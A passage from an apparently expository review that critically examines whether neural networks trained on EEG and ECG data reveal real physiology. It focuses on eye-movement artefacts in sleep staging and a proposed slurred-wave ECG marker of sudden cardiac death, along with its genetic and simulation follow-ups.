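The pattern at the eye movements is informative and was not among the features the team removed. But the front of the eye is electrically positive compared with the back, so every eye movement shifts the electric field around the head, and scalp electrodes record the shift. *Technical challenges in REM sleep microstructure classification* reports that the resulting artefacts are particularly common at electrodes on the forehead and the front of the temples, with occasional traces further back. *Seminar in Epileptology*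 calls these artefacts a key element of the REM sleep EEG and adds that small spikes from the muscles that move the eyes may accompany them.

The labels make this worse because technicians score REM sleep partly by eye movements, so a network that detects eye movements in the EEG has partly recovered the definition of the label. A network could also use the unusual lack of muscle noise in the EEG during REM sleep, when muscles are slack.

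The strength of the eye signal depends on the electrode. *Causal-aware reliability assessment of single-channel EEG for transformer-based sleep staging* added an eye recording to the input of a network that had received only one channel from the middle of the scalp. Overall accuracy rose by 4.71%, mainly because the network recognised REM sleep better. The eye recording should not have helped so much if the scalp channel had already contained a clear copy of the eye movements. The eye artefact therefore seems to be faint at such an electrode, though a network may need only a trace of it.

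The network may instead have been responding to brain activity. *Single-neuron activity and eye movements during human REM sleep and awake vision* reports that, in recordings from inside the human brain, the firing of neurons and the local EEG changed around eye movements during REM sleep. Some of this activity might reach the scalp. Either the artefact or the brain activity would produce a peak at the eye movements. Because the two occur at nearly the same time, the random shifts in Beer and colleagues' jitter check would flatten both, so the check can't separate them.

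That study of neurons used a control that would improve the maps. From each ten-second stretch of sleep, the researchers also picked random moments at least four seconds away from any eye movement. Averaging the network's maps around such moments would show whether the peak is tied to the eye movements or to REM sleep in general, but not whether the signal behind it comes from the eyes or the brain.

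To check for eye-movement artefacts, researchers could compare electrodes. An artefact should be strongest near the eyes and reverse its sign when the eyes move the other way. They could also estimate the eyes' contribution to each EEG channel, subtract it and train the network again. Another option is to use Beer and colleagues' method and put measurements from the eye recording into f. If the accuracy from g barely changed, the network would not depend on eye movements. If it fell a lot, the result would be harder to interpret, because eye movements help to define REM sleep, and the ceiling would also lower the accuracy of any real brain signal.

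Whether the pattern counts as an artefact depends on the purpose. An electrode that picks up eye movements is useful to someone building a cheap sleep monitor, but it would mislead someone who wants to know what the brain does differently in REM sleep. Beer and colleagues chose the example because the importance of eye movements is well known, and it shows that their tool can draw attention to a real pattern. If the pattern had been unknown, nobody would have had a separate recording to align the maps to.

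### Removing a feature from the recording

Few researchers seem to have taken up the method directly, and the citation database Scopus lists three citations of Beer and colleagues' paper. But others have addressed the same problem by removing a known component from the recording instead of from the representation. The network then loses that component but can keep everything related to it, so the ceiling doesn't apply.

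*A spectral audit framework reveals task-dependent aperiodic reliance across EEG and ECG* (2026) does this for the aperiodic component, the smooth background of the frequency spectrum above which rhythms such as alpha waves appear as peaks. The audit estimates how much a trained network relies on this background by altering it and observing how the network's performance changes. Reliance differed between tasks.

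A network may fail on an altered recording simply because the recording no longer resembles its training data. The audit includes a sham alteration to detect this. The performance of one pretrained EEG network, BENDR, collapsed even under the sham, so its result provides little evidence about the aperiodic background. The ECG results are also tentative, because the sharp QRS complexes make the background hard to fit. As a next step, the paper suggests training networks with a penalty on such broadband features, an approach close to that of Beer and colleagues in 2020.

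The audit shows which features a network relies on, but not where in the body they originate, which matters a great deal for sleep. *Sources of Variation in the Spectral Slope of the Sleep EEG* examined how steeply power falls with frequency, using the voltage between two electrodes behind the ears as a control that should contain little brain activity. The control's slope often differed more between sleep states than the slope measured between two electrodes on top of the head, and within each state it closely tracked muscle activity. EEG channels commonly use an electrode behind the ear as their reference, so a network that relies on the aperiodic background of the sleep EEG might be measuring muscle tension in the neck.

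## A proposed electrocardiogram marker of sudden cardiac death

Obermeyer and colleagues went further than the ECG and EEG studies discussed so far in moving from prediction to mechanism. They predicted sudden cardiac death from the ECG, drew a shape that raises the predicted risk, reduced the shape to a formula and proposed a cause. Their exchange with the journal's reviewers, published as a *Peer Review File*, contains several results that change how the finding should be interpreted.

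In a typical sudden cardiac death, the ventricles fall into a fast, disorganised rhythm and stop pumping blood. An implanted defibrillator can detect that rhythm and end it with a shock, but it is hard to know who needs one. Doctors mostly rely on the ejection fraction and treat 35% or less as high risk. But most people who die this way never had their ejection fraction measured, and about two-thirds of the defibrillators implanted because of a low value never deliver a life-saving shock.

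In the paper, "biomarker" refers to both the network's risk score and a slurred wave in lead aVL that a doctor could look for on a printout. The evidence is much better for the score than for the wave, and readers can easily mistake the score's results for evidence about the wave.

### Predicting deaths in a Swedish region

The team obtained 441,614 ECGs, nearly every one that the public health system of Halland, Sweden, recorded between 2010 and 2016, and linked them to death certificates. They counted a death as sudden and cardiac if the certificate gave a cardiac or ill-defined cause and the person died outside hospital or within a day of admission. They trained the network to predict such deaths, distinguish them from other deaths, and detect a low ejection fraction.

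The main results come from the locked 40% of patients, restricted to people under 80 without a defibrillator. That left 113,072 ECGs from 35,417 people. The network's AUC on these ECGs was 0.872, compared with 0.697 for a standard score of cardiovascular risk and 0.655 for an earlier ECG network for heart disease.

To define a high-risk group, the team looked at six defibrillator trials, in which the median rate of sudden cardiac death in the control groups was 4.9%. They then took the largest group of high-risk ECGs for which the lower end of the confidence interval for the death rate reached 4.9%. This group was the riskiest 2.2% of ECGs. Sudden cardiac death followed within a year in 7.0% of them (confidence interval 4.9% to 9.5%), compared with about 0.6% of all ECGs.

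These percentages count ECGs, and one person can contribute several. The high-risk group contains about 2,500 ECGs, of which about 174 preceded a sudden death. People who died suddenly had about five ECGs each, so the 7.0% may reflect only about 35 deaths. The team also set the cut-off by applying their rule to the locked data, rather than fixing it in advance, although this doesn't affect the AUC. The group includes only about a quarter of the ECGs that preceded a sudden death, so a doctor who relied on it would miss most of them.

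A low ejection fraction identified 1.9% of the sample, and this group had a death rate of 4.6%. In the network's high-risk group, 86.1% had no low ejection fraction on record. This is only weak evidence that the network detects something else, because only 22.5% of the sample had any ejection fraction on record. The network had also trained on detecting low values, so some of the people it flagged presumably had a weak ventricle that nobody had measured. But among people whose ejection fraction was measured and normal, those the network flagged still had a death rate of 6.4%, so it detects more than a weak ventricle.

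Much of what it detects may still be known illness. Heart failure or heart muscle disease was on record for 46% of the ECGs that preceded a sudden death, but for 7% of the others. The people who died were also about ten years older on average.

### Whether the deaths were arrhythmic

Death certificates can record a stroke or lung failure as a cardiac death, so a network trained on them could learn to predict those deaths too. The team therefore tested whether the network could predict recorded diagnoses of ventricular fibrillation and ventricular tachycardia, the two rhythms that cause most sudden cardiac deaths. In 251,858 ECGs from a health system in San Diego, recorded on another manufacturer's equipment, the network predicted a diagnosis of either rhythm within a year with an AUC of 0.822. Among the 2.2% with the highest predicted risk, 29.1% received such a diagnosis, compared with 3.8%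 overall.

Oddly, the network did worse at this in Sweden, with an AUC of 0.717. The team attributes the difference to American hospitals missing fewer of these rhythms, because they earn more when they document them. At the same predicted risk, Americans were six times as likely to have the diagnosis. Predicted risk also varied more among the American patients, which makes them easier to rank.

The payments could bias the test as well as improve it. Hospitals find these rhythms in people they admit and monitor, so a network that predicted who would soon be in hospital would also predict the diagnosis. A useful negative control would be an unrelated complication that hospitals have the same incentive to record.

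The network's ranking of patients carried over to San Diego better than its estimates of absolute risk did. In the version reviewers saw, the Swedish risk threshold flagged 22.6% of the American ECGs. After the team retrained the network on more Swedish data, the threshold flagged 3.4%, though the AUC rose only from 0.792 to 0.822. A hospital using the score would have to set its own threshold.

One reviewer noticed that in the Swedish data, among people with either a recorded arrhythmia or a sudden death, the share with a recorded arrhythmia fell as the predicted risk rose. This could mean that the network was flagging more deaths from causes other than arrhythmia among the patients it rated at highest risk. The team replied with a simulation in which doctors caught the arrhythmia about 10% less often in the riskiest tenth of patients, because more of these patients died before anyone could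 record it. This was enough to reproduce the trend, but it doesn't establish that missed arrhythmias caused the trend in the real data.

The Taiwanese data provide a more direct test. Staff at a Taipei hospital had investigated 257 cardiac arrests individually and attributed 96 to an arrhythmia and the rest to other causes, such as lung failure or a neurological emergency. For each patient, and for 4,011 randomly chosen visitors to the same emergency department, the team used the latest ECG from before the visit, excluding any from the last two days. This exclusion avoids the main problem in Oberdier and colleagues' study, which used patients' ECGs from the day before the arrest. The median gap between the ECG and the visit was 391 days.

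The network separated future arrhythmic arrests from controls with an AUC of 0.767 (confidence interval 0.706 to 0.823). For the other arrests, which served as the negative control, the AUC was 0.582 (0.529 to 0.636). If the network had mainly detected old age or frailty, the two AUCs should have been about equal. The AUC for the other arrests is still above chance (0.5), so perhaps 30% of the network's advantage over chance reflects a general tendency to be ill.

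This is one of the best-designed checks in the paper, but it controls only for what the two kinds of arrest share. People with arrhythmic arrests are more likely to have hearts with scarring or a poor blood supply, which doctors can often already see on an ECG. The staff also read the patients' medical records, so a history of heart disease may have made them more willing to call an arrest arrhythmic. The result supports the claim that the score is specific to the heart, but it isn't evidence that the score contains new information.

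### Patients who already had defibrillators

If the network identifies preventable deaths, high-risk patients with a defibrillator should die less often than similar patients without one. The team fitted a linear regression to the locked data, this time including people with defibrillators:

probability of sudden cardiac death = a + b·H + c·D + d·H·D + terms for age and sex

H is 1 for a high-risk ECG, and D is 1 for a patient with a defibrillator. Without the last coefficient, d, the model predicts a rate of 0.45% + 6.39% − 0.19% = 6.65% for high-risk patients with a defibrillator. The estimate of d was −3.62 percentage points, which reduces this rate by 54.4%. As a check, the team repeated the calculation for patients with a low ejection fraction and found a reduction of 67.5%, within the 50% to 88% range from randomised trials.

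Patients did not receive defibrillators at random, and the team warn that unmeasured differences between patients could bias the result. Their figures for deaths from all causes suggest they did. High-risk patients with a defibrillator had a death rate 12.6 percentage points below the predicted 32.4%. Defibrillators mainly prevent deaths from arrhythmia, yet fewer sudden cardiac deaths account for only 3.6 of those points.

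Some of the remaining nine points could be arrhythmic deaths that the certificates missed. But doctors also tend not to implant a defibrillator in someone they expect to die soon of another disease, and many of these patients must have been very ill, since their predicted death rate was 32.4%. The team think the lower overall mortality makes it more likely that the model finds preventable deaths, but the lower mortality seems at least as likely to be a sign of the confounding they warn about. They call a randomised trial in high-risk patients crucial.

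### From a risk score to a slurred wave

To find out what the network was responding to, the team paired it with a variational autoencoder and altered real heartbeats to raise their predicted risk. The autoencoder compressed one beat, seen from all twelve leads, into 512 numbers. The team altered each of 56 randomly chosen beats until its predicted risk reached the 90th percentile or they had taken 2,000 steps. This took hours per beat.

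This setup limits what the pictures can show. The predictor that guided the changes was trained on single beats, so the pictures could not show anything about rhythm. The target risk was also fairly low, since the rate of sudden death rises steeply only above the 90th percentile and the high-risk group begins near the 98th. The altered beats may therefore show what makes an ECG moderately risky but not what distinguishes the high-risk group.

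Most of the changes were familiar ones that cardiologists associate with poor blood supply to the heart. The heart's electrical axis, the average direction in which depolarisation travels, turned to the left, so the QRS complex grew taller in leads I and aVL and lower in lead III. This often happens when disease blocks the left anterior fascicle, a thin branch of the heart's conduction system. The R wave also grew less than usual from one chest lead to the next.

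The unfamiliar change was at the end of the QRS complex in lead aVL. In the team's published example, the complex in the low-risk beat ends with a sharp negative S wave. In the altered beat, the S wave is gone and the R wave slurs down to the baseline. As far as the team know, nobody had described this change before.

One reviewer asked whether the change depended on the starting beats. The team answered that they had run the procedure several times and the change was consistently most visible in aVL. A count of how many of the 56 beats lost their S wave would have been more exact.

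### What the formula measures

To test the shape in other patients, the team needed a number that anyone could compute. They used two, both measured from the R peak to the end of the QRS complex. If x(t) is the voltage in aVL at sample t, and N is the number of steps in that interval, these are

D₁ = (1/N) · Σ |x(t+1) − x(t)|

D₂ = (1/N) · Σ |x(t+2) − 2·x(t+1) + x(t)|

D₁, the mean absolute first difference, is the average change in voltage per step. D₂, the mean absolute second difference, is the average change in slope, so it is large when the trace bends sharply. Both should be low when the wave is slurred.

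At 500 samples a second, an interval of 20 steps lasts 40 milliseconds. If the voltage falls evenly from 1.0 to −0.2 millivolts in 15 steps and returns to zero in the other five, it travels 1.2 + 0.2 = 1.4 millivolts, so D₁ is 1.4/20 = 0.07. In a slurred beat that falls evenly from 1.0 to zero, D₁ is 1.0/20 = 0.05. But if the original beat keeps its sharp S wave and is only 70% as tall, D₁ is 0.98/20 = 0.049.

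| Shape after the R peak | D₁ (mV per step) | D₂ (mV per step) | D₁ divided by R height |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp S wave | 0.070 | 0.006 | 0.07 |
| Slurred, no S wave | 0.050 | 0 | 0.05 |
| Sharp S wave, 70% of the height | 0.049 | 0.004 | 0.07 |

So D₁ can't distinguish a slurred wave from a low one. In fact, it doesn't measure slurring as such. If the trace falls to the bottom of the S wave and then rises to the baseline without any other turns, then

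D₁ = (R height + 2 × S depth) / N

however smooth or abrupt the fall is. All three quantities are ordinary ECG measurements. The shape may be a new sign, but this way of measuring it combines old ones.

Low voltage can't explain the altered beats, because their QRS complexes in aVL grew taller. It could be the explanation among real patients, since a low QRS complex is an established sign of some heart muscle diseases, such as the one caused by the phospholamban mutation, and also occurs in people with obesity.

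The team checked whether D₁ and D₂ add information beyond known features. According to the *Peer Review File*, their regressions controlled for heart rate, the durations of the P wave and the QRS complex, the QT interval (raw and corrected) and the direction of the electrical axis in two planes. None of these measures the height of the QRS complex. The axis gives the direction of the electrical signal but not its size.

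A simple fix would be to divide D₁ by the height of the R wave, as in the last column of the table. The low beat then has the same value as the original, and only the slurred beat stands out. Researchers could also add R height and S depth in aVL to the list of known features and test whether D₁ still predicts death.

Another problem is finding the end of the QRS complex, which is harder when the wave fades gradually into the baseline. If the software placed the end of the first beat four steps too late, D₁ would drop from 0.070 to 1.4/24 = 0.058, even though the heartbeat had not changed. Controlling for QRS duration should remove some of this error, but probably not all.

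### How well the marker predicts

Obermeyer and colleagues write that the feature "robustly predicts sudden cardiac death". But according to the *Peer Review File*, D₁ and D₂ in aVL each had an AUC of only 0.58 in the Swedish patients used for validation before the team opened the locked data. The full network's AUC in the same patients was 0.84, so either measure alone has about a quarter of the network's advantage over guessing. Of the 1.8% of ECGs that D₁ ranked riskiest, 1.4% preceded a sudden death, compared with 6.1% of those the network ranked riskiest and 0.5% of all ECGs.

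A reviewer had asked how much of the signal came from aVL, so the team calculated D₁ and D₂ in every lead. The next table shows some of the results. The last two columns, from the regressions with controls, give the percentage-point change in the yearly risk of sudden cardiac death when D₁ or D₂ is one standard deviation higher ("n.s." means not statistically significant).

| Lead | AUC of D₁ | AUC of D₂ | Change in risk, D₁ | Change in risk, D₂ |
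|---|---|---|---|---|
| aVL | 0.58 | 0.58 | −0.10 | −0.03 (n.s.) |
| I | 0.58 | 0.60 | −0.10 | −0.04 (n.s.) |
| III | 0.61 | 0.63 | −0.16 | −0.09 |
| V5 | 0.59 | 0.62 | −0.17 | −0.06 |
| II | 0.53 | 0.58 | −0.08 | +0.09 |
| aVR | 0.49 | 0.55 | −0.02 (n.s.) | +0.15 |

D₁ in aVL predicts sudden death when controls are included. A value one standard deviation below average is associated with a risk 0.10 percentage points higher, about a fifth of the average risk of 0.52%. This is similar to the effect of left axis deviation (0.08 percentage points), a sign that cardiologists already use.

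D₂ in aVL does not significantly predict sudden death in Sweden (p ≈ 0.2), although it does predict recorded arrhythmias in the same patients. The published article describes the coefficients for both features as "large, negative and significant" in Sweden and the United States, with and without controls. For D₂ and sudden death in Sweden, that description is stronger than the result the reviewers saw, unless the final analysis gave a different result.

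The failure of D₂ matters because, in the worked example, D₂ distinguishes a slurred beat from a low one. The low beat still bends sharply at the bottom of its S wave. Real waves have rounded corners, so D₂ would never be exactly zero, but it should still be lower for a slurred beat. If slurring explained the extra deaths, we would expect D₂ to predict them at least as well as D₁. But only the D₁ result survives the controls, and low voltage could also produce that result.

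However, D₂ is very sensitive to noise. Random errors of only 0.005 millivolts per sample would alone produce an average second difference of about 0.01, more than the 0.006 of the sharp S wave in the example. Muscle noise could therefore hide a real effect of slurring. It might also explain why a higher D₂ is associated with more deaths in leads II and aVR, the opposite of what the marker predicts. Smoothing all the recordings in the same way before computing D₂ would help test this.

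Lead aVL also doesn't stand out in these figures. Lead III has higher AUCs, and with controls, D₁ has a larger effect in leads III and V5. The team said that this "challenged our prior belief" and concluded that the marker reflects a diffuse process throughout the heart muscle. They also trained a separate network on each lead, with AUCs from 0.78 to 0.82, and drew the same conclusion. But all twelve leads record the same heart from different directions, so nearly anything that changes the heartbeat, including age, would show up in most of them. Good predictions from every lead are therefore consistent with a diffuse process, but also with many other explanations.

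In their reply, the team call D₁ and D₂ a simple proxy for the shape, which is itself only part of what the network uses. They highlight the features to generate physiological hypotheses, not for their predictive power. That is reasonable, since a weak predictor can still point to an important mechanism, but it means nobody should quote the AUC of 0.872 in support of the slurred wave.

### Smoothing by the autoencoder

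A decoder that drops fine detail could by itself turn a sharp S wave into a slur. Patlatzoglou and colleagues found that even their best autoencoder lost faint, high-frequency components, which sharp turns depend on. The problem could easily be worse for altered beats, because high-risk beats are rare and a decoder trained on few examples of a shape tends to produce a blurred average of them.

Obermeyer and colleagues can partly answer this objection with real recordings. The median beat of the high-risk ECGs differs from that of the low-risk ECGs in much the same way as the altered beats differ from the originals, and this comparison doesn't involve a decoder. But taking a median over many people smooths the trace if their S waves come at slightly different times, so a group with more varied S-wave timing would appear more slurred.

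The regressions avoid both problems because the team computed D₁ and D₂ from each patient's own recording. Smoothing by the decoder therefore can't explain why a low D₁ is associated with more deaths. At most, it could have led the team to look for slurring when the real difference between the patients is something else that lowers D₁. To check the decoder, the team could pass real high-risk and low-risk beats through it unaltered and compare how much D₁ and D₂ fall in each group.

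The team also mention that a saliency map highlights the same part of the QRS complex, but this adds little evidence because such maps tend to highlight the QRS complex anyway.

The changes were harder to see when the team compared the ECGs of people who died suddenly with everyone else's. They take this as a sign of how useful the network is, since a person comparing the two groups would have missed the pattern. We would also expect this result if the shape is closely related to the network's score but only weakly related to death, and an AUC of 0.58 is consistent with that.

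### Data that could still test the marker

The team discovered the marker without using the locked data. They did all the work with altered beats on the other 60% of patients, and they say it needed too much computing and human review to repeat. They consider this acceptable because their purpose was to generate a hypothesis.

That seems fair for the altered beats, but computing D₁ and D₂ in the locked ECGs doesn't require an autoencoder or a human reader. The team chose the lead, interval and formula after looking at beats from the first 60%, so the associations in those patients may be somewhat too strong. The definition was fixed after that, so the locked patients would have provided a clean test of it.

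The best independent evidence comes from San Diego, where both features predicted recorded arrhythmias. The association is therefore unlikely to be specific to the Swedish patients or their ECG machines, but this result doesn't show whether slurring or low voltage is responsible. In Taiwan the coefficients were similar in size but not significant, which is unsurprising given so few arrests.

### The fibrosis hypothesis

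The team then asked what could cause both a slurred wave and sudden death. If the slurring gets worse towards the end of the QRS complex, the electrical wave may become more disorganised as it crosses the heart. They imagined a flat sheet of heart muscle with small obstacles scattered at random. Each obstacle splits the wave, so more and more of it travels at an angle to its original direction. An electrode that faced the wave at the start would record less and less of it.

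This might be easiest to see in aVL because its positive electrode is closest to the base of the heart, where depolarisation ends. Or aVL may line up with the electrical axis of high-risk patients, which has turned to the left.

Fibrosis, a build-up of collagen between the muscle cells, could create the obstacles because collagen does not conduct electricity. It could also explain the change of axis, because the left anterior fascicle is thin and scattered damage can easily interrupt it. The idea that fibrosis causes sudden death is older than this study, as the team acknowledge.

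The team ran a preliminary test using MRI scans that a small number of the Swedish patients had already had. For these scans, doctors inject a gadolinium contrast agent, which lingers where there is more space between the cells. Areas that stay bright (late gadolinium enhancement) usually indicate fibrosis. A blinded review found subtle, diffuse enhancement of the left ventricle significantly more often among patients in the riskiest 10%. The team also read the notes that cardiologists had written after seeing high-risk patients' scans and found no mention of this enhancement.

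The blinding is a strength, because faint enhancement is easy to see if you expect it. But the review grouped patients by the network's score, not by whether they had the slurred wave, and the network also responds to signs of ordinary heart disease, which often leaves scars. The scans suggest that people with a high score have more fibrosis, but they provide no direct evidence that fibrosis causes the slurring. To test that, researchers would need to compare patients with and without the slurred wave who have similar scores on everything else. Doctors had also ordered these scans for medical reasons, so the patients may not resemble the rest of the sample.

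Other work supports the general idea that fibrosis is relevant to sudden death and that an ECG can reveal it. The review *Late gadolinium enhancement imaging and sudden cardiac death* (2025) describes enhancement on MRI as a powerful tool that could help predict sudden death. *The spatial ventricular gradient is a non-invasive, vectorcardiographic correlate of cardiac fibrosis* (Stabenau, Matos and colleagues, 2026) links a different ECG measure to fibrosis. It would be interesting to know whether D₁ provides any information about fibrosis that their measure doesn't.

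The hypothesis requires fibrosis that is fine and evenly spread. MRI can miss this kind of fibrosis, and only a biopsy can confirm it. In Scientific American's *AI found a hidden heart-risk signal in 100-year-old ECG technology*, Obermeyer calls the link preliminary and notes that biopsies have not yet confirmed it.

### Reactions and attempts to replicate

Changxin Lai, a biomedical engineer who reviewed the study for *Nature* and wrote an accompanying analysis, told Scientific American that it had "extracted new knowledge from an artificial intelligence model". Lai finds this remarkable because generations of cardiologists have studied the ECG. Sumeet Chugh, who directs a centre for cardiac arrest prevention at Cedars-Sinai and was not involved, called the research important but said that much more was needed before doctors could use such findings to choose patients for defibrillators.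 These views are compatible because Lai is talking about discovery and Chugh about treatment. Obermeyer doesn't recommend a defibrillator based on the score either, and suggests using the score to decide who should have further tests.

A follow-up study is under way. HCPLive's *New AI Tool May Effectively Predict Sudden Cardiac Arrest Risk* (2026) reports that doctors will notify people the network flags and offer them a patch that monitors the heart continuously. (The article also says the American and Taiwanese tests are still to come, but the *Nature* paper already includes them.) Continuous monitoring would catch arrhythmias that hospital records miss. But to show that the score works, the study would also need to monitor some people the network did not flag.

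No independent group appears to have published a replication or a critical letter by early December 2026. The team have not released the network's weights because they are unsure how European data-protection law applies to them, so other researchers can't run the network on their own patients. When a reviewer expressed disappointment at this, the team replied that anyone can compute D₁ and D₂ from an ordinary ECG and that the Taiwanese recordings are freely available. Those recordings include only 96 arrhythmic arrests, which are probably too few to show whether the marker remains predictive after correcting for the height of the R wave. Any hospital that can link its old ECGs to later deaths could test this.

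## From a repeatable association to a mechanism

Suppose another hospital measures D₁ in its old ECGs, corrects it for the height of the R wave and finds that it still predicts sudden death. The association would then be fairly secure, but nobody would know what in the heart produces it. A claim about mechanism, such as the fibrosis hypothesis, names a process in the body that produces both the pattern and the outcome.

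If such a claim is right, increasing the process should increase both the pattern and the outcome, and reducing it should reduce both. Changing the pattern alone should not affect the outcome. For example, moving an arm electrode alters the wave in aVL but not the patient's risk of dying. Researchers can rarely change a process like fibrosis at will, so much of the evidence comes from inherited differences between people and from computer models of the heart.

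### What inherited variants can show

A genome-wide association study tests millions of DNA variants, one at a time, for a link with a trait. The trait can be a number that a neural network computes from an ECG. Because the study involves so many tests, researchers usually require a p-value below 5 × 10⁻⁸, which is 0.05 divided by a million. A variant that meets this threshold marks a locus, a stretch of the genome that often contains several genes, so researchers need other evidence to decide which gene is responsible.

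People get their genetic variants at conception, and no later illness, drug or ECG machine can change them. This rules out several explanations that make ordinary associations hard to interpret. If a learned feature is linked to variants in a gene for a heart ion channel, the feature probably reflects the heart's electrical activity, at least in part.

But a variant can affect the ECG in many ways. For example, a variant that makes people heavier puts more tissue between the heart and the electrodes, which reduces the amplitude of the QRS complex, and it may also raise the risk of death through diabetes. It would then be associated with both a low D₁ and early death, even if nothing in the heart muscle connected the two.

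### The ECG phenogroups

In *Prognostic Significance and Associations of Neural Network–Derived Electrocardiographic Features*, Sau, Ribeiro and colleagues (2024) started with an existing network that recognises six common ECG diagnoses, including atrial fibrillation and several kinds of slow conduction. They removed its final layer and kept the 5,120 numbers that the network had learned to compute for each ECG. A clustering algorithm then grouped 1.56 million Brazilian primary-care patients by the similarity of their numbers into three "phenogroups", without any information about who later died.

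Over an average of 3.7 years, 6.1% of phenogroup B died, compared with 2.2% of phenogroup A. The death rate in B was 2.57 times as high, but adjusting for age, sex, known heart disease and the six diagnoses reduced this ratio to 1.20. Information that doctors already had therefore accounted for most of the difference. The team then assigned people in five other cohorts to the same clusters without refitting anything. Phenogroup B did worse in all five, but not always after adjustment.

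| Cohort | People | Extra risk in B significant after adjustment? |
|---|---|---|
| Brazilian primary care (original data) | 1,558,421 | Yes |
| Boston hospital patients | 188,972 | Yes |
| UK Biobank volunteers | 42,386 | Yes |
| British civil servants | 5,066 | Yes |
| Brazilian public servants | 13,739 | No |
| Patients with Chagas disease of the heart, caused by a parasite | 1,631 | No |

In Boston, B had 3.22 times A's rate of death from cardiovascular causes, but also 2.36 times its rate of death from other causes. The clusters probably partly reflect age or general ill health.

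For the genetic study, the team compared A and B in 31,119 UK Biobank participants, adjusting for age, sex, height, body mass index and ancestry. Variants at four loci passed the threshold. Two of the genes at these loci, SCN5A and SCN10A, code for sodium channels, and mutations in SCN5A cause some cases of Brugada syndrome. A third, CAV1, codes for a membrane protein that earlier work had linked to arrhythmias. The fourth, ARHGAP24, helps regulate blood vessel growth and cell shape, and has no established role in the heart.

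This is good evidence that the clusters partly reflect how electrical impulses travel through the heart, but weaker evidence of anything new. The network had learned to recognise slow conduction in its original training, and people in phenogroup B have longer PR intervals, QRS complexes and QT intervals on average. Earlier studies had already linked all four genes to conduction or to these intervals. The results were similar when the team left out everyone with any of the six diagnoses, but people can have slightly slow conduction without a diagnosis. Comparing people with the same PR interval and QRS duration would show whether any of the loci is related to the rest of the pattern.

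ARHGAP24 is the most interesting of the four because its effect on the heart is unknown. The study links it with a group of people who die sooner, adding to its known link with ECG intervals.

### From the genes to the outcome

The four loci are associated with the phenogroup, and the phenogroup with death, but it doesn't follow that the loci affect anyone's risk of death. Mendelian randomisation addresses this by testing whether people who inherit variants that raise a trait also have more of the outcome. It assumes that the variants affect the outcome only through that trait.

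CTSU, a research unit at the University of Oxford, describes a study of this kind on the PR interval in almost 300,000 UK Biobank participants, 19,000 of whom had atrial fibrillation. Genetic variants that predict a longer PR interval were associated with a lower risk of atrial fibrillation. Heart failure, high blood pressure, diabetes and the size of the left atrium did not explain the association.

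We would have guessed the opposite from phenogroup B, whose members have longer PR intervals and, in Boston, almost three times the odds of later atrial fibrillation. Perhaps the PR interval can be long for different reasons. Inherited differences in ion channels might slow conduction without causing fibrillation, while damage to the atria might do both. Two people with equally long PR intervals could then have different risks, one above average and the other below.

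### Learned features compared with standard measurements

In *Unsupervised feature extraction using deep learning empowers discovery of genetic determinants*, Sieliwonczyk, Sau and colleagues (2025) later tested whether learned features help find genes that standard ECG measurements miss. They trained a variational autoencoder on about a million heartbeats from Boston to describe each beat with 20 latent numbers. They then ran genetic studies of these numbers and of 11 standard measurements in about 31,000 UK Biobank participants.

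The latent numbers led to 65 loci and the standard measurements to 51. The two sets shared 38 loci, leaving 27 found only with the latent numbers and 13 found only with the standard measurements. But the 11 standard measurements covered only rates, intervals, durations, axes and counts of beats, not wave heights, so some of the 27 loci may simply affect wave heights. Earlier ECG studies had already found all but one of the 65.

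To look for more loci, the team relaxed the threshold, which gave 46 candidates, and tested them in 18,987 participants whose data had arrived later. Six had an effect in the same direction with a p-value below 0.05. If none of the 46 were real, chance would produce about one such result (46 × 0.025), so most of the six are probably real. One is near TRIOBP, and a form of the protein it codes for interacts with a potassium channel in the heart. Sieliwonczyk and colleagues recommend following up such genes in heart muscle cells grown from stem cells and in animals such as zebrafish.

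*Deep representation learning of electrocardiogram reveals biological insights in cardiac phenotypes* (Yeung, van de Leur and colleagues, 2025) reports 170 loci for 32 latent numbers, but its main analysis did not adjust for height or weight. Earlier studies had linked 34 of the loci to height, 32 to blood pressure and 19 to waist measurements. Some of the loci may act through body size, so it is too early to treat each one as a clue about heart muscle. The overlap doesn't prove that they do, because a gene could affect height and the heart separately.

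Adding another signal can further increase the number of loci found. *Applying multimodal AI to physiological waveforms improves genetic prediction of cardiovascular traits* reports 13.0% more loci when a network learned from one ECG lead and an optical recording of the pulse together than when it learned from each separately. Researchers would still have to work out what each extra locus does.

### Which tissue changes reproduce the pattern

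A computer model of the heart lets researchers change one property of the tissue and keep everything else the same. The model divides the heart into small pieces, calculates how the electrical impulse spreads through them, and works out the voltages that electrodes on the skin would record. For example, in *Computational modelling of the impact of anatomical changes on ECGs*, Kariman, Gillette and colleagues (2025) increased the heart's mass by 10% to 100% without altering its electrical properties, which would be impossible in a living heart.

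In *Electrocardiogram phenotypes in hypertrophic cardiomyopathy caused by distinct mechanisms* (2018), Lyon, Bueno-Orovio and colleagues used such models to explain ECG patterns they had earlier found with machine learning. Hypertrophic cardiomyopathy thickens the heart muscle and can cause sudden death. The earlier analysis sorted patients by their ECGs, and two of the resulting groups were clearly abnormal. Group 1A had a normal QRS complex but inverted T waves in leads V4 to V6. Group 3 had deep, wide S waves in the same leads.

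The team took one typical patient from each group, plus one from a group with a nearly normal ECG, and built a model of each patient's heart and chest from an MRI scan. They then introduced possible causes one at a time and compared the simulated ECGs with the recorded ones.

| Change in the model | Result in leads V4 to V6 |
|---|---|
| Thick walls, normal tissue | Normal shape |
| Disordered muscle fibres | Little change |
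| Slower or faster conduction in one region | Altered QRS complex, but no deep S wave |
| Blocked branches of the conduction system | Mostly a wider QRS complex |
| Poor coupling between the conduction system and the muscle | Deep, wide S wave, as in group 3 |
| Slower repolarisation at the tip of the heart, with or without the septum | Inverted T wave, as in group 1A |
| Slower repolarisation in the septum only | Upright T wave |

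(The septum is the wall between the ventricles.)

The negative results may be the most useful. Thickening alone produced neither pattern, even though thick muscle defines the disease and was the obvious explanation. The positive results are more tentative. Lyon and colleagues call poor coupling the only way to reproduce group 3's QRS complexes, but it was only the only one among the causes they tried. They also modelled just one patient per group, and compared the general shape and direction of the waves instead of measuring the fit.

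### Different hearts with the same ECG

Even a perfect fit would not identify the cause. Grandits, Gillette and colleagues (2024) demonstrated this in *Accurate and Efficient Cardiac Digital Twin from Surface ECGs*, using a simulated heart in which they knew exactly when each piece of muscle depolarised. They gave a fitting program only the resulting QRS complexes, let it adjust where and when the impulse first entered the muscle, and ran it 20 times from different random starting points.

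All 20 solutions reproduced the 12-lead ECG with correlations above 0.994, but they differed widely in what happened inside the heart. One region of the left ventricle was among the first to depolarise in one solution and among the last in another. The timing was wrong by about 20 milliseconds on average, a large error for a process that normally takes 80 to 100 milliseconds.

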